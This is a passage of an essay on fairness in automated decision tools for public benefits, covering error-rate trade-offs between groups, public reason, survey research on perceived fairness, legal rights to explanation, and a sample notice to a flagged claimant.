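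The office can test itself by imagining the groups reversed, so that the accurate tool wrongly rejected 11% of men's valid claims and 1% of women's. If the office would then have delayed the launch or paid for better training data, Anna has a serious complaint, even if no available tool makes fewer errors. Using the equal tool wouldn't address her complaint, because rejecting 130 more men and 30 more women than the accurate tool does shows no concern for anyone.

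Mark can also say that his claim was valid and that the office should have decided it on what he wrote. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration in how they form beliefs about them and how they act on those beliefs. On this view, it matters how the balanced tool reaches its figures. If it applies a stricter threshold to men, Mark may have lost because of his sex and not because of anything in his claim. He has less to object to if the developers' choice of training data happened to make his claim harder to classify. If the equal tool reaches equal rates by discarding information that would have shown men's claims to be valid, the office is deliberately ignoring relevant evidence.

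Nobody can claim a right to a decision made without generalizations. An official with ten minutes per file also relies on patterns from earlier cases and gets some valid claims wrong. Mark can reasonably expect the office to take the relevant facts into account as well as it can with an acceptable amount of time and money, and to have someone review the decision if he objects.

### Reasons that both sides can accept

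Mark, Anna and the officials may never agree which of these arguments is best. Defenders of public reason, which John Rawls did much to develop, think that people who exercise power over others should justify it in terms that all reasonable citizens can accept, whatever their religious or moral views. On this view, the office can tell Mark that people should get money they are entitled to, that the law should protect women and men equally, or that public money is limited, but it can't simply say that its engineers are egalitarians or that the supplier's method is scientifically advanced.

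Public reason also limits what claimants can complain about. If officials used to favor one religion and the office corrects those officials' labels, members of that religion may lose an advantage, but they can't reasonably demand it back. Mark's complaint is different because his claim was valid all along.

This standard easily rules out the equal tool, but reasonable people could accept either of the others, so it matters who chooses between them. A minister or senior official who has to defend the choice in public has a better claim to make it than a developer setting $\lambda$ in a training script. On these figures, the accurate tool seems easier to defend, provided that people review its rejections and the office keeps trying to reduce its errors against women. If the balanced tool raised the error rate for men by one point instead of seven, the two tools would make the same total number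 of errors, and priority for the worst-served group could reasonably decide between them.

### What people say they prefer

Survey answers depend heavily on how researchers describe the choice. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, online workers saw two algorithms' predictions for ten people, along with the true outcomes, and picked the more discriminatory algorithm. Demographic parity best matched the answers of 80 out of 100 participants in a crime scenario and 73 out of 100 in a cancer scenario. When the researchers replaced demographic parity with other measures and tested 50 new people in each scenario, about half gave answers that matched none of the options. The two algorithms in each pair were equally accurate, so participants never had to give up accuracy for parity.

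The study then asked people to choose among the three algorithms in the table above. Participants gave more weight to accuracy when errors could mean a long prison sentence than when they affected a bail payment. The question gave accuracy for women and men but didn't separate false positives from false negatives. The sample was 12% Black and 74% liberal, and participants had no personal stake in the choice.

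Other researchers have found support for equal error rates. According to Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, participants in one study of bail preferred equal false-positive rates, and those in another, on child maltreatment, wanted both true-positive and false-positive rates to be equal.

In a newer survey, *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked people about the trade-off directly. They recruited 777 people in the United States between April and August 2025. Each considered an automated system used for medical insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages. For the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, the options ranged from a system that "strongly favors brunettes" but is otherwise correct to one that favors nobody and is highly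 incorrect. Participants' priorities depended heavily on the scenario, and some were willing to accept bias to get an outcome they wanted. Participants also saw unfair results as inaccurate, so they may not have treated fairness and accuracy as separate goals.

About 43% of the sample said they belonged to a minority group, but the researchers didn't know which participants had been through such a decision. Only about half the participants, roughly 100 per scenario, were asked about fairness. Favoring brunettes also lacks the history that makes racial bias so serious. And because the only unbiased system was highly inaccurate, participants who rejected it may have been objecting to levelling down. They might have accepted a small loss of accuracy if it helped a badly served group.

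Lima and colleagues' two experiments, with 1,193 participants, suggest that people disagree most about explicit preferences for a group. In the bail experiment, some participants read about an algorithm that was more likely to recommend release for members of historically marginalized groups than for other defendants with similar charges and records. Participants from racial minorities rated it as highly as an algorithm that treated every group the same, while those from the dominant racial group rated it as poorly as one that favored privileged groups. In the hiring experiment, the split was between liberals and conservatives. Telling participants that past decisions had been unjust didn't change their views of the algorithm. Averaging over the whole sample would have hidden these disagreements.

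### Human judges, algorithms and reasons

People also care how a decision is made. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments on Americans recruited to match the national population. The first, with 1,710 people, used three scenarios, in which a man lost a dispute over a damaged camera, was denied bail, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The second experiment repeated the bail scenario with 5,086 people.

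| Change in average fairness rating | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Reasoning that people can follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, a hearing and understandable reasoning together raised ratings by about as much as using an algorithm lowered them. An algorithm with both would therefore score about as well as a human judge with neither. But human judges' ratings also rose when they offered a hearing and understandable reasoning, so this comparison makes the algorithm look better than it should if courts already hold hearings. The participants' answers suggest that they rated algorithms lower mainly because they thought them less accurate and less thorough. They were told nothing about error rates by group, so the results can't show whether people would accept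 a more accurate tool with unequal error rates.

Adding a human reviewer has a surprisingly large effect on how fair people think a decision is. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. When a human made the final decision after consulting an algorithm's recommendation, the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions disappeared, even if the human barely checked the recommendation. The gap closed fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate.

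Reasons can have a similar effect. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, surveyed 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender and education. Participants read official decisions about moving an asylum seeker, allocating a daycare place and admitting a student. Some notices gave no reason, and the others gave one of four kinds. The table shows how much each kind raised the fairness rating on a 7-point scale, compared with no reason:

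| Reason in the notice | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| The office followed the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The criteria and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The criteria and what caused the result | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Reasons about the person's own case raised the ratings most. They also cut the gap in ratings between human and automated decisions to about 0.2 points, compared with more than twice that for the other notices. Even a sentence about "applicable regulations" raised the ratings, although it gave the applicant almost no information. The sample represented the German public by age, gender and education, but the researchers did not set out to recruit asylum seekers for the asylum scenario.

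### What acceptance can justify

Public acceptance matters partly because people are more likely to obey legal decisions they consider fair. It can also help an office choose between two defensible options, such as the accurate tool and the balanced tool, because how much a wrongful rejection should count is partly a question of values. People who have dealt with an office may also know about harms its officials have missed, such as the cost of traveling to an interview.

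Acceptance doesn't make a tool accurate or a reviewer careful. The experiments suggest that an office could raise its ratings by hiring reviewers who barely read the files, or by adding an empty sentence to its letters, though neither change would help Anna. A majority also can't consent on behalf of a minority. If 80% of claimants approved of a tool that fails second-language writers, their approval would do little to justify it if most of them wrote in their first language.

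A useful survey would recruit people whose claims the office had recently decided, including enough people from each group the tool serves badly to report that group's answers separately. It would describe each option by the number of people wrongly rejected, in the languages claimants use. The office could also swap the groups at random in these descriptions, so that some women see a tool that works worse for men. If people accept a balance only when the extra errors fall on another group, their acceptance is weak evidence that the balance is fair.

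### What people can demand

Someone who has lost a benefit needs to know why before she can argue her case or avoid the same problem next time. Philosophers who defend a right to explanation often start from this interest in speaking up for oneself, and hold that it creates a right if it is seriously threatened and protecting it isn't too great a burden. Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, similarly base explanation rights in court on the value of being able to contest a decision. By contrast, *No right to an explanation* argues that there is usually no such right, even on grounds of public reason. The burden of explaining is a fair objection when decisions are trivial or explanations are hard to produce. It's much weaker when an office stops someone's rent money and already has the reasons on file.

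The law gives people part of what they need. In State v. Loomis, the Wisconsin case about COMPAS, Eric Loomis also argued that he couldn't properly challenge a score whose calculation the company kept secret. The state's supreme court disagreed in 2016, reasoning that he could check the information about himself that went into the score and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing a score to warn judges that the method is secret and that some studies have raised concerns about how it classifies minority defendants. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

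Some later American courts have been less tolerant of secrecy. In 2017 a federal judge let Houston teachers pursue a due process claim over secret performance scores that could lead to their dismissal, because they had no meaningful way to check the scores. In State v. Pickett (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a defendant could have the source code of a DNA analysis program examined under a protective order. Neither ruling binds Wisconsin courts or concerns a text classifier.

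EU privacy law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning would probably apply to a benefits office whose staff almost always follow a fraud flag, even if a person formally approves each decision. The office would then normally need a law that authorizes the process and protects the claimant's interests.

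In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but merely handing over a complex formula is not. If a company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must see the information and weigh the two sides' interests. These rulings apply to benefits offices, but separate EU rules govern police and criminal courts.

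Article 86 of the AI Act covers both fully automated decisions and those a person makes with a tool's help. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask the office for a clear and meaningful explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including asylum and benefits, though other laws can create exceptions. People may not be able to use it until December 2027, because it depends on the high-risk rules that the EU postponed.

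EU Court rulings from 2023 and 2025 don't bind British courts. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has its own protections for people affected by significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, including information about the decision and a chance to contest it.

None of these rules clearly entitles a person to see an office's error rates by group or its reasons for rejecting another model, so an office that wants to justify its choice has to volunteer this information.

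### A model notice

Suppose the office chose the less accurate of the two fraud filters in the previous section, because it wrongly flagged fewer honest claimants from an ethnic minority. It could send this notice to someone whose claim the filter flagged:

> We are checking your housing benefit claim. We have not decided that you did anything wrong, and we will keep paying you during the check. A computer program flagged your claim. An officer, Ms. Reed, then read it and saw that you gave your monthly rent as £640, but the figure in your tenancy agreement is £460. Please tell us which is right. The program makes mistakes. In a test on 10,000 past claims, about one in four of the people it flagged had made an honest claim. It wrongly flagged 5% of honest claimants from the ethnic majority and 7.5% of those from an ethnic minority. We are trying to reduce this difference and will publish new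 results in June. Another program found 400 more fraudulent claims in the same test, but we rejected it because it wrongly flagged 20% of honest claimants from an ethnic minority. You can reply by phone, by letter or in person until March 30, in any language, and we will provide a free interpreter. You can also ask for another officer, who will not see the program's result. If you disagree with our final decision, you can appeal to an independent tribunal, and the advice center on the back of this letter can help you for free.

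The notice puts the rent discrepancy first because the claimant can act on it. She may have swapped two digits, for example. The notice includes the error rates to show her that a flag is far from proof, and to remind the officer of this. The office should test the notice on claimants, since many people find percentages confusing and "75 in every 1,000" may be clearer.

The notice includes instructions for responding to a flag but no list of suspicious phrases. Officials may worry that it helps people evade the filter, but that concern would justify withholding only such a list. Refugees International has asked whether US asylum officers give applicants a chance to explain when the government's text-matching tool flags them, and a notice of this kind would answer that question.

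If the urgent-message tool fails to flag a message from someone who writes that she has no food, she won't receive any notice and won't know that the tool made a decision about her. The office therefore needs a general warning on the page where claimants write. It could say that a program helps staff find urgent messages but misses about one in six, and give a phone number for emergencies.

### Why group figures aren't enough for one person

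The claimant might reply that the filter's error rates give her no reason to accept what happened to her, because they describe thousands of other people and she knows her own claim was honest. She is right that they don't justify a finding against her. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. A spectator picked at random probably didn't pay, but it would be wrong to make that person pay damages on this evidence alone. Similarly, the fact that about three-quarters of the filter's flags are correct isn't a good enough reason to stop one claimant's money.

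The office needs group figures to answer a different complaint, that it should never have used this filter on her. It has to compare the filter with the alternatives, which requires statistics about many people. If she belongs to the ethnic minority, she can see from the figures that the office gave up some accuracy to protect honest people in her group, and that it hasn't fully succeeded. She may still think the remaining gap is too large, and she can use the figures to argue that.

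The office needs evidence from her file to justify the decision on her own claim. A counterfactual explanation may not supply it. For example, it might show that the filter would not have flagged her if she had written "my landlord put the rent up" instead of "rent gone up again". That may accurately describe how the filter works, but her wording isn't a legal reason to suspect fraud, and the filter's sensitivity to it is a reason to doubt the filter. Lists of the words that most influenced a prediction have a similar weakness, and some attempts to reduce bias have made such lists less faithful to the model. An officer should be able to point to something in the claim that would justify a check even if no program had flagged it. If the officer can't find anything, the office should end the check.
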